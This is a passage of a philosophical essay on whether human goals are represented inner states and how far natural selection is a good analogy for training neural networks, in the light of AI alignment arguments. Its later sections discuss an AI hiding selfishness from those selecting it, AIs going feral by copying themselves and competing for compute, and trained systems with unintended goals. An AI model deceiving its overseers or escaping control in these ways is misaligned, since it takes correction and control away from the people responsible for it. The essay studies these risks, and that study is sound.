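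The case of P.S. is similar. His explanation of the shovel was false. He chose it with his left hand because the right half of his brain had seen snow. Gazzaniga and LeDoux could tell that the explanation was false only because they knew which hidden state had produced the choice. An experiment of this kind therefore shows that the person explaining the behaviour may not have access to its inner causes, but it cannot show that there are none.

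People do sometimes seem to be wrong about the goal itself, though. Bibb Latané and John Darley, who studied bystanders in emergencies, asked participants in every way they could think of whether the presence of others had affected them. The participants always said no, although they had helped less when others were there. If fear of embarrassment held them back, they cared about avoiding embarrassment but did not know it or would not admit it.

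Carlsmith's example therefore cannot carry premise 1 alone, but outcome devaluation tests that premise without asking anyone for a report.

### Improvised motives and useful descriptions

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people have little access to the workings of their minds. In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), the behavioural scientist Nick Chater goes further and argues that there is no hidden store of beliefs and desires to access. On his account, the brain improvises one thought at a time, drawing on memories of earlier thoughts, and we mistake its fluent answers for reports of beliefs and desires that were already there. He discusses Anna Karenina, who throws herself under a train in Tolstoy's novel. Because she is fictional, there is no fact about her real motive beyond what Tolstoy wrote. Chater argues that if a real Anna had survived and told us why she jumped, her answer would also have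 been an interpretation.

Preference reversals fit this view well, since people seem to work out a bet's value only when someone asks. But an improvised goal can still be a cause. Suppose the traveller to Lisbon had no stored wish on Monday to see her friend, and came up with the plan on Tuesday after finding an old photograph. When the railway cancels her train on Wednesday, she looks for a bus because she expects it to take her to him. By Wednesday, then, her state meets the definition of a represented goal.

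Chater's account is stronger against the idea that people keep fixed goals for years. But we still need to explain why a mathematician returns to the same conjecture each morning. If she rebuilds the goal every day from her notes and memories, it can still direct her work, and it will be as stable as those notes and memories. Chater disagrees with ordinary psychology largely about how the brain keeps a goal between the times when it matters.

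The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we attribute goals to a thing by taking the "intentional stance" toward it. We treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. In Dennett's view, if this reliably predicts a great deal of its behaviour, the thing really does have beliefs and desires, and no further inner fact is needed. He thought such attributions are not fictions, because they describe real patterns. Someone who could predict the movement of every atom in a stock exchange but had no idea that people were buying and selling would miss such a pattern.

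Dennett gave an example of a goal that exists only as an interpretation of behaviour. A programmer said of a rival's chess program that it thought it should get its queen out early. This description predicted many of the program's moves, but nothing in the program represented that goal. The tendency came from the interaction of many other rules.

Some human goals may be like that. A friend may observe that a man is always trying to win his father's approval, although thoughts of his father play no part in his choice of job or car. But the chess program is a poor model for the people in the devaluation experiments, whose choices depended on what they expected to get. Dennett could have accepted this, since he never denied that some useful descriptions correspond to states inside a system. He just didn't require such a state for something to have a goal. People often do have one, but we have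 to check case by case.

### Stated intentions that change behaviour

If goals were only interpretations made afterwards, getting people to state one in advance should not affect what they do. Peter Gollwitzer and his colleagues have tested this with if-then plans, in which a person decides to take a certain step toward her goal if a certain situation arises. In one study, Gollwitzer and Veronika Brandstätter asked students to write a report on how they spent Christmas Eve and send it no more than two days later. Some of them also had to decide exactly when and where they would write it. About three quarters of this group met the deadline, compared with about a third of the others.

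In 2006 Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran pooled 94 such tests with more than 8,000 participants. On average, adding an if-then plan improved results by 0.65 standard deviations, which would put a typical planner ahead of about 74 per cent of people who had only the goal. Effects outside the laboratory can be much smaller. In a 2011 trial at a large American company, letters that prompted employees to write down a date and time for a flu vaccination raised the vaccination rate from 33 to 37 per cent.

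An if-then plan is in effect a heuristic that a person sets for herself and may then carry out with little thought. Even so, its effect seems to depend on her goals. Sheeran, Thomas Webb and Gollwitzer found in 2005 that such plans helped students to study more only if the students strongly intended to study, and in a second experiment the plans worked only when the relevant goal was active. People seem to use the heuristic for the sake of an outcome and to stop using it when the outcome stops mattering to them.

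The experiments are limited because writing down a time and place also works as a reminder, and some participants may want to please the experimenter. Both explanations still place the cause inside the participant, since a reminder achieves very little if the person does not want to act on it.

People's false accounts of their own choices can affect what they choose later. When Johansson and his colleagues had participants choose again between the same pairs of faces, they were more likely to pick the face they had first rejected but believed they had chosen. Thomas Strandberg and others found similar changes in political attitudes after secretly altering people's answers to a questionnaire. Some participants still leaned toward the altered answers a week later. The shift was larger when people had explained the altered answer as their own.

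*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* allows that a self-aware AI might attribute goals to itself, but holds that "the behaviors come first, and goal-attribution happens later". In people, an attribution that follows one action still comes before many others. For example, a woman might help at a refugee centre twice because a friend asked her to, decide that she must care about refugees, and sign up for an Arabic course to be more useful there. If she then hears that most of the new families speak Dari and changes courses, the goal she ascribed to herself is guiding her choices, even if it misdescribed her reasons for the first two visits. The experiments on faces and politics show only changed preferences, not planning of this kind, but they show that a mistaken self-description can shape later choices.

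### Fodor's frog

The philosophers' argument would hold even if everyone knew their own minds perfectly. A frog snaps at small dark things that move past it. Most of these are flies, so the frog gets fed. Suppose a state in its brain triggers the snap. Does that state represent a fly or a small, dark, moving dot?

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, argued that natural selection cannot determine whether a frog aims at flies or at dark dots. In a pond where all the dark dots are flies, a frog that aims at dots catches as many flies and leaves as many offspring as a frog that aims at flies. The frog's mental state might even stand for "fly or air-gun pellet", as long as nobody has fired pellets across the pond. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the word "or". Fodor was sure that thoughts have definite contents, so he eventually concluded that something was wrong with the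 theory of natural selection.

The philosopher Alex Rosenberg drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that if Darwin's theory implies that thoughts have no definite content, we should give up definite content, because the evidence for the theory is overwhelming. He also thought that Fodor had misunderstood selection, which only filters out bad traits and does not pick out good ones. For example, blood contains a molecule that carries oxygen and also looks red. A variant that carried oxygen badly would disappear, but a variant of another colour might do well, and the laws of chemistry are enough to explain why. Selection has never separated flies from dots in this way in the frog's pond. Rosenberg accepted the same result for people and urged readers to take seriously the possibility that we never think about flies as such, only about some long list of alternatives that we could not put into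 words.

Belrose and Pope cite Rosenberg in their case against goal realism. They argue that Fodor wrongly assumed that a perfectly determinate inner goal exists and that selection has to get it right. In their view, real representations are always fuzzy, because they are "human abstractions derived from regularities in behavior". Evolution and gradient descent therefore have the easier task of producing systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

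But a vague goal can still cause behaviour. Someone who wants to live near the sea may not know whether six kilometres counts as near, yet she sells her flat in Birmingham and looks at houses in Brighton. She would stop looking there if her job were moved to Leeds. The vagueness of her goal makes it impossible to predict whether she would accept a house six kilometres inland, but it does not show that she has no internal representation of the sea.

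The claim about human abstractions has its own difficulty, because an abstraction is something a person thinks and is therefore already a representation. If representations exist only because people interpret behaviour, we need an account of the interpreters that does not rely on further interpreters. A reductionist can answer that interpreting is also just behaviour, but then calling something an abstraction no longer explains anything.

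Wentworth agreed that Fodor was deeply confused, but he thought Belrose and Pope had misidentified the confusion. He called their statement about the easier task correct but "very incomplete." It is incomplete because the phrase "likely to encounter" limits it to ordinary situations. In the pond, it makes no difference whether a frog snaps at any dot or relies on some further sign of a real fly. In a laboratory where someone rolls lead pellets past it, a frog that snaps at any dot would swallow the pellets, while one that relies on the further sign would still eat only flies. Belrose and Pope themselves list it as an open question which learned patterns will dominate in situations unlike the training data, and facts about the inner mechanism would help answer it.

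### Theories that let function fix content

Other philosophers have tried to use biological function to show that evolution can settle what a state represents. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped ancestral hearts to spread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that this idea answers part of Fodor's objection, because even when two effects always occur together, only one of them may have caused the trait to spread.

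That is not enough to determine what the frog's state represents, because detecting dots and swallowing food both helped frogs survive, and frogs got their food by detecting dots. A theory has to specify which link in this chain the state represents, and two leading theories differ on this.

Ruth Millikan works out what a representation means by looking at the system that uses it. *Teleosemantics* (2016) illustrates her approach with monkeys' calls, whose meaning is determined by how other monkeys respond. In the frog, the system that catches prey uses the signal. Snapping helped ancestral frogs only when there was something nutritious at the spot, so on Millikan's theory the signal means that frog food is there. Karen Neander looks instead at what the visual system evolved to respond to. It cannot detect nutrition, so selection cannot have favoured it for responding to nutrition. On her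 theory the signal represents something small, dark and moving, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has made no visual mistake.

Paul Pietroski imagines a species called the kimu, who were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that red things trigger. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see the red of the sunrise. The mutation spread only because the climb keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Millikan's theory implies that the state represents the absence of snorf, while Neander's implies that it represents red. Pietroski points out that if you planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly walk over to it.

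Neander's answer is plainly better for predicting what the kimu will do. It also allows a mismatch between a creature's goals and the selection criterion. Defining a goal's content as whatever made the goal useful to ancestors would rule out much of this mismatch. David Papineau's theory comes close to doing so, since it holds that a desire is for the effect that led selection to favour it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the problem that people may want sex without wanting the babies that made the desire useful.

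New goals are a further problem for Papineau. The encyclopedia's example is a desire to dance around a magnolia tree on a starry night while wearing two carrots for horns. Probably nobody has ever wanted this, so no ancestor can have benefited from it. The natural answer is that people build new goals out of older concepts, as they build new sentences out of familiar words, so only the parts need a history of selection or learning. Anyone who thinks that a mental state's function determines its content needs some such answer to explain a wish to prove a theorem. Much of the explanation then comes from the brain's ability to combine concepts instead of from evolution.

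None of these theories has won general acceptance. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports an apparent consensus that no proposed solution to the frog problem is convincing, although it offers one of its own. According to *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, some philosophers at Rutgers University, where Fodor taught, consider the whole project a failure, though the post itself holds that the theories made important progress. The lack of an agreed theory is a reason to be cautious about saying exactly what a brain state represents. It is much weaker evidence that brain states represent nothing, because the devaluation experiments, which don't rely on any of these theories, established that rats use information about outcomes.

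### What people can do that frogs cannot

Fred Dretske, another philosopher in this tradition, thought that learning might help to settle content. He discussed marine bacteria that are poisoned by oxygen and contain tiny magnets, which pull them down toward mud with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet above the bacteria, they swim up to their deaths. We could say that they mistook the surface for mud, or that they correctly followed a magnetic field. Because they have only one way of finding the mud, nothing favours one description over the other. Dretske suggested that an animal that can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing is different, because no fixed list of signals will cover everything it might come to use.

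A collector who wants a painting by Matisse may start by judging the style, then learn to read auction records, and later ask a laboratory to test the pigments. If the laboratory finds a pigment that nobody sold until after Matisse's death, she returns the picture, although it looks the same as before. We can no longer explain her behaviour by saying that she wanted something that looks like a Matisse. She also paid for the test before she had any reason to doubt the picture, so we cannot easily say that she began to want a genuine one only when the result arrived.

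A person who bites into a wax grape puts it down, looks more closely at the others and perhaps asks the host where the real fruit is. She can tell a grape from something that looks like one, and she treats the difference as a reason to correct what she did. A frog has almost none of this ability. It keeps snapping at the wrong things and learns little from experience.

This narrows the content of human goals a great deal but doesn't make it perfectly precise. Barry Loewer objected to Dretske that learning stops at death, so the list of signals an animal has learned to use is eventually complete. We might appeal to what the collector *would* have learned if she had lived longer, but there would still be forgeries that no test could expose. Fodor also pointed to properties that always go together, such as having three sides and having three angles. A person's behaviour toward shapes won't show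 which of these she has in mind, although her words might. The remaining uncertainty hardly matters for the argument from human planning, because Premise 1 only needs states that stand for outcomes precisely enough to guide a choice and to adjust it when the facts change.

### Behaviour or mechanism

In a footnote, Belrose and Pope give another argument that behaviour is more basic than goals. They claim that a person's goal cannot change unless her behaviour would change in at least one possible situation. Philosophers would say that goals *supervene* on behaviour, and they usually take this as a sign that behaviour is the more basic of the two. Belrose and Pope reply to doubters that a change of goals with no effect on behaviour in any situation would have no practical consequences.

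The conclusion does not follow, because goals could supervene on behaviour, as Belrose and Pope claim, and still cause it. A thermostat's setting is an example. If you turn the dial from 20 degrees to 21, there is some room temperature at which the thermostat will behave differently. No two settings produce the same behaviour at every temperature, so the setting supervenes on behaviour in Belrose and Pope's sense. Yet the setting helps to explain why the heater came on, and not the other way round.

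Their phrase "possible scenario" also covers far more than anyone could observe. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation of limited length by looking up a stored reply to anything the other person could say. Suppose a similar machine stored the traveller's response to every possible situation. If goals are only patterns in behaviour, the machine has the same goals as the traveller. By the definition used here it has none, because nothing in it stands for an outcome and helps to choose the action. But the table would be far too large to fit in a brain. A person who copes well with thousands of new situations must therefore be working out some of her responses, and knowing how she does it helps to predict what she will do in the next one.

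The footnote adds that goals may not depend on the brain alone, because a change in someone's surroundings might change her goals while her brain stays the same. The usual support for this idea is Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about a distant planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. Your exact duplicate there wants a drink of that liquid, while you want water. But you and your duplicate would make the same movements in any situation. If your goals still differ, they do not depend on behaviour alone either, unless "behaviour" includes which liquid each of you is drinking. The example therefore gives no reason to think that goals depend on behaviour rather than on the brain.

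Wentworth pointed out that a reductionist can instead reduce goals to some mechanism inside a system, which is just as respectable scientifically as reducing them to behaviour. A reductionist of this kind believes in nothing mysterious, but agrees with goal realism's causal claim that inner states representing outcomes help to produce behaviour. Wentworth, who had missed the footnote on a first reading, later called it "at least a decent argument", though he did not accept it.

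He also complained that the end of the essay came close to behaviourism about language models, and that psychologists had good reasons for abandoning behaviourism about people. Belrose replied that those reasons seemed pretty bad to her. She argued that behaviourism is in any case much more plausible for AI, because the equations of training methods such as REINFORCE, an early form of reinforcement learning, directly raise the probability of some actions and lower that of others.

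Reward made Adams and Dickinson's rats more likely to press a lever. The rats had also learned which food the lever produced, but a behaviourist could not have inferred this from the schedule of rewards; the devaluation test revealed it. Similarly, the equations of REINFORCE specify which actions should become more likely, but training can make them more likely only by changing the network's weights, and many different mechanisms might result.

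## Comparing natural selection with the training of networks

The mechanism a network ends up with may depend on how training changes its weights. Premise 3 of the argument from human planning is that gradient descent resembles natural selection in whatever respects allowed selection to produce goals. To test this, we have to decide what in human history to compare with training, then find out what produced planning there.

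### What corresponds to what

The oldest comparison is between the whole of human evolution and a single training run. Hubinger and colleagues rely on it when they call evolution a base optimiser and human brains mesa-optimisers. Both processes make a huge number of small changes that tend to improve some measure of success, and both start from something with no goals. Evolution is therefore a more natural comparison than learning within a human lifetime for asking whether goals can arise where there were none, since an infant already has hunger and curiosity.

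Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects it. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly grow and the methods that kept it aligned stop working. People who predict it often point out how quickly human technology outran human evolution. Pope replies that human evolution worked on two levels. The brains of one generation learn for a lifetime, and then death wipes out what they learned. Meanwhile, selection slightly changes the mix of genes. If a brain makes two updates a second for 20 years, the number of updates per generation is:

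2 × 31.5 million seconds × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion

Culture lets people pass on some of this learning. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. On his account, human abilities grew rapidly because people began to keep some of the enormous amount of learning that had been going to waste, and AI developers don't waste learning in this way. To repeat the human case, they would have to build an inner learner with its own rewards, give it billions of times more updates than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised.

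The figures are rough, since nobody knows what counts as one update of a brain, but the gap is so large that Pope's conclusion about speed would hold even if they were off by a factor of 100. However, his argument is about how suddenly abilities grow, and a process that wastes most of what its brains learn can still produce brains that plan.

Pope prefers to compare training with the learning a person does within a lifetime. A young brain starts with partly random connections and adjusts them in response to rewards and failed predictions. Networks also start from random weights and learn from prediction and reward, and language models, like people, learn from a great deal of human language. Alex Turner and Pope argue that because people come to care about things in the world, some mechanism must produce this caring, and researchers can study it. Pope claims only that lifetime learning is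 far more informative about AI than evolution is, not that it is very informative.

The weakness of this comparison is that a newborn's brain, unlike a blank network, has a layout, learning rules and rewards that selection adjusted over hundreds of millions of years. If people form goals partly because of those adjustments, a network with a similar learning rule might not form any.

One of Pope's critics instead compared lifetime learning to what a trained model does within a single context, the stretch of text it can take into account at once. The model's weights stay fixed while it reads, as an animal's genes do while it lives. The model can learn a new task from a few examples in the text, but it loses what it learned when the conversation ends. On this view, training corresponds to evolution after all. Models that write long chains of reasoning fit this comparison better than earlier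 ones, because they may take thousands of steps before they receive a score in training.

But unlike a newborn, a model begins each conversation with detailed knowledge of physics, law and human motives. Training can also make particular sentences in a chain of reasoning more or less likely, whereas an animal's observations do not change the genes it passes on. The comparison is useful mainly as a reminder that a network with fixed weights can still acquire a goal. If a user asks a network to plan a journey and it chooses steps because of where they lead, it has a represented goal for the length of that conversation.

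### Feedback, credit and the choice of environment

The main features of the three processes differ as follows:

| Feature | Natural selection | Lifetime learning | Training a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The mix of genes in a population | Connections in one brain | Weights in one network |
| Feedback | Numbers of surviving offspring | Frequent rewards and failed predictions | A measured error or reward for each batch |
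| How credit reaches the parts | Indirectly, over many generations | Through signals in the brain that scientists partly understand | Through a calculated slope for every weight |
| Who chooses the environment | Nobody | Parents, teachers and the learner | Mostly the developers |
| Learning afterwards | Animals with brains learn throughout life | Continues until death | Often only within a context |

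We can measure feedback in bits, where one bit is enough to halve a set of possibilities. If half the young in each generation survive to breed, selection supplies at most about one bit per generation. A breeder who kept only the best animal in a thousand would supply about ten. Gradient descent calculates a slope for every weight at every step. These slopes all come from the same batch of examples, so a network with 100 billion weights does not gain 100 billion independent facts. But each slope shows which way to move one weight, whereas an animal's death does not show which of its genes contributed to it.

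Finer feedback can improve either a planner or a set of heuristics, so by itself it is weak evidence about whether a network will represent goals. It should, however, give developers more influence over what the network does.

The last row of the table is relevant to the usual story about ice cream, in which evolution trained people in one environment and their behaviour went wrong when they moved to another. Pope objects that this story describes two training runs. A child who grows up near an ice cream shop learns to want ice cream because eating it is rewarding, and her brain never trained on the savanna. Her ancestors' brains were separate copies of a similar learning system, with different experiences. A better human parallel for a network that meets new conditions after training would be a forager who first tastes ice cream at forty, though even she would still be learning.

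This is a good objection to using the human taste for ice cream as evidence of how a trained network will behave in new surroundings. It does not weaken the case for represented goals, because both the forager and the child learned to plan.

### What genes can specify

Pope's preference for lifetime learning gets support from a calculation about the size of the genome. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possible letters, so it can carry 2 bits:

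3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits = 0.75 gigabytes

An adult brain has roughly 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the connections between them. Picking out one neuron from 86 billion takes about 36 bits. A list that named only the neuron at the far end of each synapse would therefore need:

100 trillion × 36 bits = 3,600 trillion bits = 450 terabytes

That is 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. Even a list with one bit per synapse would be nearly 17,000 times too long. Estimates of the number of synapses vary several-fold, and people carry two nearly identical copies of the genome, but neither fact comes close to accounting for a difference that large.

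Genes therefore cannot list every connection in a large brain, but they can encode rules for forming connections, such as making one type of neuron grow toward another. A few lines of code can likewise draw a pattern of a million dots. In small animals, even a full list might fit. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. Naming the target of each synapse would take less than 10 kilobytes, and the worm's genome can hold about 25 megabytes. Spiders build webs without being taught, so genes can evidently produce quite complicated behaviour, and the calculation does not show that every goal is learned.

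A stronger reason to think that most human goals are learned is that people have to learn the concepts those goals involve, as the mathematician did with prime numbers. Her brain stored that concept in connections that formed during her life. Genes cannot attach a reward to those connections in advance, because where they form depends on her experiences. Genes can attach a reward to sweetness, which reaches the brain along a predictable nerve, and perhaps to a few simple patterns such as the shape of a snake. Turner makes the same point about families. Genes don't specify who your sister is, but crude rewards and a lot of learning lead most people to care about their relatives.

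The human case is more relevant to networks if genes supply only crude rewards and a way of learning. People would then acquire goals such as proving a conjecture by learning during their lifetimes, which is the stage that most resembles training.

The small genome may also have favoured planning in a way that training does not. Selection acts on a short string of DNA, which determines the detailed structure of the brain only indirectly. Hubinger and colleagues call this route from DNA to brain an "information funnel", and it creates pressure to keep the brain's design compact. A general ability to work out what to do may take less DNA than thousands of ready-made responses. Gradient descent has no such funnel, because it sets each weight directly. A network with 100 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which is over 250 times the capacity of the human genome and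 leaves a lot of room for heuristics.

### When planning beats heuristics

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, consider when training would favour a network that searches for good actions over one that has simply stored them. Variety in the tasks is one condition. They illustrate it with a simple model, in which training has a budget of P bits to divide among N situations that each need completely different behaviour. It can spend part of the budget, f(x), on building a planner that supplies x bits of its own in whatever situation it faces. Each situation then receives:

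(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose training has 1,000 bits to allocate, and a planner uses 500 of them but supplies 20 bits in each situation. With 10 situations, training that puts everything into heuristics gives each situation 100 bits, while training that builds the planner gives each only 50 + 20 = 70. With 100 situations, heuristics alone give each 10 bits, while training that builds the planner gives each 5 + 20 = 25. The two approaches break even at 25 situations, which is the 500 bits the planner uses divided by the 20 it supplies, and the planner is better above that number.

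Hubinger and colleagues apply the model to plants and animals. Selection's limited influence is spread over a very wide range of conditions, so the behaviour it fixes directly, as in plants, has to be simple. An animal with a nervous system can work out a response to the conditions it encounters.

The model exaggerates the advantage of planning, because real situations overlap. One commenter pointed out that GPT-2, an early language model, did well on many tasks with a single method of prediction, so it did not need a separate policy for each task. Another noted that search helps only if a system knows its options and can accurately predict and evaluate their results, so a system that plans poorly may do worse than one that follows good habits.

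The second condition is compression. Suppose training rewards a network for solving one very long maze. The network could memorise every turn, or it could learn a short procedure for solving any maze. If training favours compact solutions, it may produce the general procedure even though the network never saw a second maze. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions, so there is some pressure toward compactness even without a funnel.

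Two other pressures favour heuristics over planning. Searching for a plan takes time whenever the network runs, while a stored response is quick, and in 2019 developers typically used far more computation to train a network than to run it. Planning may also be hard to develop in small steps, because a partly formed planner may get no more reward than a network that cannot plan. Time is less of a limit for networks that can save intermediate results, so long chains of written reasoning should make planning more useful than it was for networks in 2019.

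People in the comments disagreed about whether heuristics might be enough however hard the task. One critic thought a large enough collection of heuristics could play excellent chess. A member of the team replied that AlphaZero, a program that combines a network with built-in search, would probably be no better than a human International Master if that search were removed. He admitted that the network might also be doing some search itself.

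Another commenter invented a game that should defeat any heuristic. Two players take turns adding an A or a B to a string, and after each move a standard scrambling function replaces the string with one that looks random. The first player wins if the string begins with a 1 after ten turns. No position looks better than another, so a player has to work through the possible sequences of moves. The critic replied that his claim was about realistic tasks, and the commenter suggested machine learning research as one that seems hard to do without search. Scientific work in general is hard in the same way, because the useful next experiment is often one that nobody has tried.

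Training on human text adds a pressure that was absent when evolution began. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network which predicts people may need to reason about how they pursue their aims, and may then reuse that reasoning to pursue aims itself. A commenter objected that being able to reason about photosynthesis does not make a system able to photosynthesise. The objection is only partly right, because planning is a kind of reasoning and photosynthesis is not. Still, a novelist can work out what a murderer would do next without wanting anyone dead. Similarly, a person's aim would become the network's own represented goal only if it helped choose the network's actions.

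### The cost of separating goals from abilities

A network that plans need not have a goal slot. Beren Millidge, whom Belrose and Pope quoted against such slots, describes the tradeoffs in *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023). A fully separated system has one part that predicts the results of actions, another that scores those results, which would be the goal slot, and a third that finds the best plan. Planning everything afresh takes a lot of computation, so developers often train a network to go straight from a situation to an action, or to an estimate of how good the situation is. Such a network is fast, but if its reward changes, much of what it learned may be useless. Millidge therefore expects systems to fall between full separation and full mixture, depending on their constraints, and he thinks both people and powerful networks do.

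Wentworth's reply that evolution produced modular organisms fairly answers the claim that training a system as a whole rules out separate parts. But natural selection may have favoured modules for a reason that doesn't apply to gradient descent. Mutations are random, and one that disturbs the heart, liver and brain together is likely to be fatal. When organs develop fairly independently, a mutation can improve one without ruining the rest. Gradient descent calculates changes to all the weights together, so it can coordinate changes to interdependent parts.

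Varied training may restore some of the separation between a network's abilities and its goals. A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* noted that large models trained on broad data can pursue almost any goal a person might plausibly have. An assistant that books flights for one user and checks proofs for the next benefits from being able to use its abilities for either task. Such an assistant is more flexible than a network trained to play one game, though it might have limits or preferences that no user can change.

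### Selective breeding

Some critics of the comparison with natural selection think selective breeding is a better analogy. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that natural selection is a fairly weak analogy, chiefly because developers can shape training deliberately. If someone bred humans to be friendly and corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction, he thinks they would quite likely stay that way across the present range of human behaviour. If the breeders were careful, he expects that breeding would fail only at a level of ability far beyond ours.

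Others have developed his comparison since *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared. They point out that breeders selected dogs for behaving well around people, not for leaving descendants in every possible environment, and that most breeds now rarely attack anyone unprovoked. On this view, trainers should have even finer control, because breeders have to wait for useful variations to appear, while gradient descent computes which way to change each weight. But a superintelligent dog might still be dangerous, because it might replace us with owners it liked better.

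A member of MIRI's staff, giving a personal view, answered with the example of the tiger's coat. Tigers are bright orange because their prey cannot easily tell orange from green. Selection favored coats that hid tigers from deer, regardless of how they looked to humans. A trainer may likewise leave unchanged, or change by accident, whatever the tests do not measure. Even though breeders of bulldogs and pugs started with a familiar animal, they got breathing problems along with the faces they wanted. Defenders of the breeding comparison reply that trainers can use billions of examples, and that results differ less between training runs than one might fear. Those are reasons to expect training to be more predictable than breeding, but a predictable process can still produce something its developers forgot to test for.

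Breeding is much better evidence about the content of goals than about their origin. Wolves could already hunt and learn before anyone tamed them, so breeders only had to change what their animals wanted. The closest match in AI is late training, when developers adjust a network that has already learned a great deal from text. Evidence from breeding cannot show whether the network already represented goals of its own before this adjustment.

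### Selection among finished systems

Developers also choose between finished networks, copying some and retiring others. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that this competition meets the conditions for natural selection and will favour selfish AIs that seek dominance. Boudry and Friederich dispute this in *The Selfish Machine*. They accept the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring inherit the difference. AI development can meet all three, but dog breeding also meets them and has produced obedient animals.

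Boudry and Friederich use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian. In a typical Darwinian case, variation is undirected and mostly small, offspring inherit from a few parents, and nobody chooses which offspring survive. AI companies, by contrast, borrow ideas from many earlier systems, redesign large parts at once, and pick the results they want. This human selection makes AI development resemble domestication, which biologists usually define by human control over reproduction.

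Domesticated AIs are not necessarily safe, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could select AIs for lethality. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that AIs which "go feral", by copying themselves and competing for computing power without supervision, could evolve selfishness and put people in grave danger. They disagree with Hendrycks about what happens while someone with foresight does the selecting. The selector need not be human, because an AI that planned its own successors would also be using foresight.

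Boudry and Friederich call an AI selfish in the full sense only if its own survival is among its unconditional goals. A chess program may seem to want to win without meeting that standard. They also consider the suggestion that a selfish AI might hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. They reply that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so the deception cannot explain how the selfishness arose. Selection among finished systems might spread or suppress goals, but training has to produce them first.

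### Which differences matter for represented goals

Some of the differences weaken the case for represented goals. Networks have no narrow genome that favours a compact planner over a large store of responses. Trainers can also correct behaviour directly, which selection cannot do. An animal that meets a new predator has to cope with the responses and learning ability it already has, because no genetic change can arrive in time to help it. If a network fails at a new task, its developers can add examples and retrain it. Enough examples may cover everything that a network that sorts post will ever meet, so we have little reason to expect it to plan.

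These differences matter less as tasks become longer and more varied. Nobody can supply examples of every fault a network might meet while running a factory for a year, and even if someone could, a stored response to each would be hard to learn. Training for such a task therefore applies the same pressure that Hubinger and colleagues think favoured planning in animals. This makes Premise 3 more plausible for a network that manages a factory than for one that sorts post.

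The differences that critics stress most often mainly affect which goals a network would have. Developers choose the data and the rewards, which should give them more influence over a network's goals than natural selection had over ours. Pope's point about separate training runs weakens the inference from condoms and ice cream to networks with unintended goals, and the example of dogs suggests that deliberate selection can produce animals that suit us. Someone could accept all of this and still expect networks to have represented goals, since a network that reliably wanted what its developers intended would also have one. The difficulty of separating a goal from the rest of the network affects whether anyone could change that goal without retraining much of the network.

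## Weighing the human case as evidence

Accepting that people have represented goals, and that natural selection built the brains that form them, doesn't settle how much this should change what we expect of trained networks. A fact can be true and relevant but almost worthless as evidence for a claim, because it would probably have been true even if the claim were false.

Suppose you wake up and see that the street is wet. Rain in the night would certainly have wetted it. After a dry night there is a 10 per cent chance that something else did, so a wet street is ten times as probable after rain as after a dry night. That figure of ten is the likelihood ratio. To update your opinion, you multiply it by the odds you started with:

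new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the evidence if its rival is true)

If you thought rain and a dry night equally likely, your odds of rain go from 1:1 to 10:1, a probability of about 91 per cent. In a town where cleaners hose the streets on 80 per cent of mornings, the ratio is only 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, and a wet street raises the probability of rain from 50 per cent to 56. The ratio can never be greater than 1 divided by the probability of the evidence under the rival hypothesis, because no probability can be greater than 1.

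### Do people want reward or the world?

The alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Alex Turner applied this method to a related question in an online discussion that had begun by March 2023. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo had objected to forecasts that networks trained by reinforcement learning will come to want reward itself. He argued that reward should be a hard goal to learn because it is an abstract concept and only distantly related to what a network observes. He added that people care very little about how the reward centres in their brains connect to everything else.

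Turner defended the comparison with people by pointing out that humans learn partly by reinforcement, yet care about many things in the world, such as their children, and not only about the signals that drive their learning. This is more likely if reinforcement learners usually come to care about the world than if they usually come to care about reward, so the human case favours the first hypothesis.

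Christiano agreed about the direction of the evidence but thought it extremely weak. Over millions of generations, selection favoured animals that were good at getting things done in the world. It could favour particular kinds of reinforcement learning and add other machinery to the brain, so people would probably care about the world even if reinforcement learners usually care about reward. He gave 80 per cent as an example of that probability and concluded that the human case could multiply the odds by at most 1.25.

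Christiano's written version contains a slip. He gave 80 per cent as the probability that people would care about the world if reinforcement learners do *not* usually care about reward, and he divided by that figure. The result is still a maximum of 1.25, but it limits how far the evidence can favour the view that reinforcement learners want reward, and nobody was claiming that it favoured that view. He almost certainly meant the probability that people would care about the world even if reinforcement learners usually want reward, which he had just called "fairly high". Only on that reading is 1.25 the limit on Turner's update.

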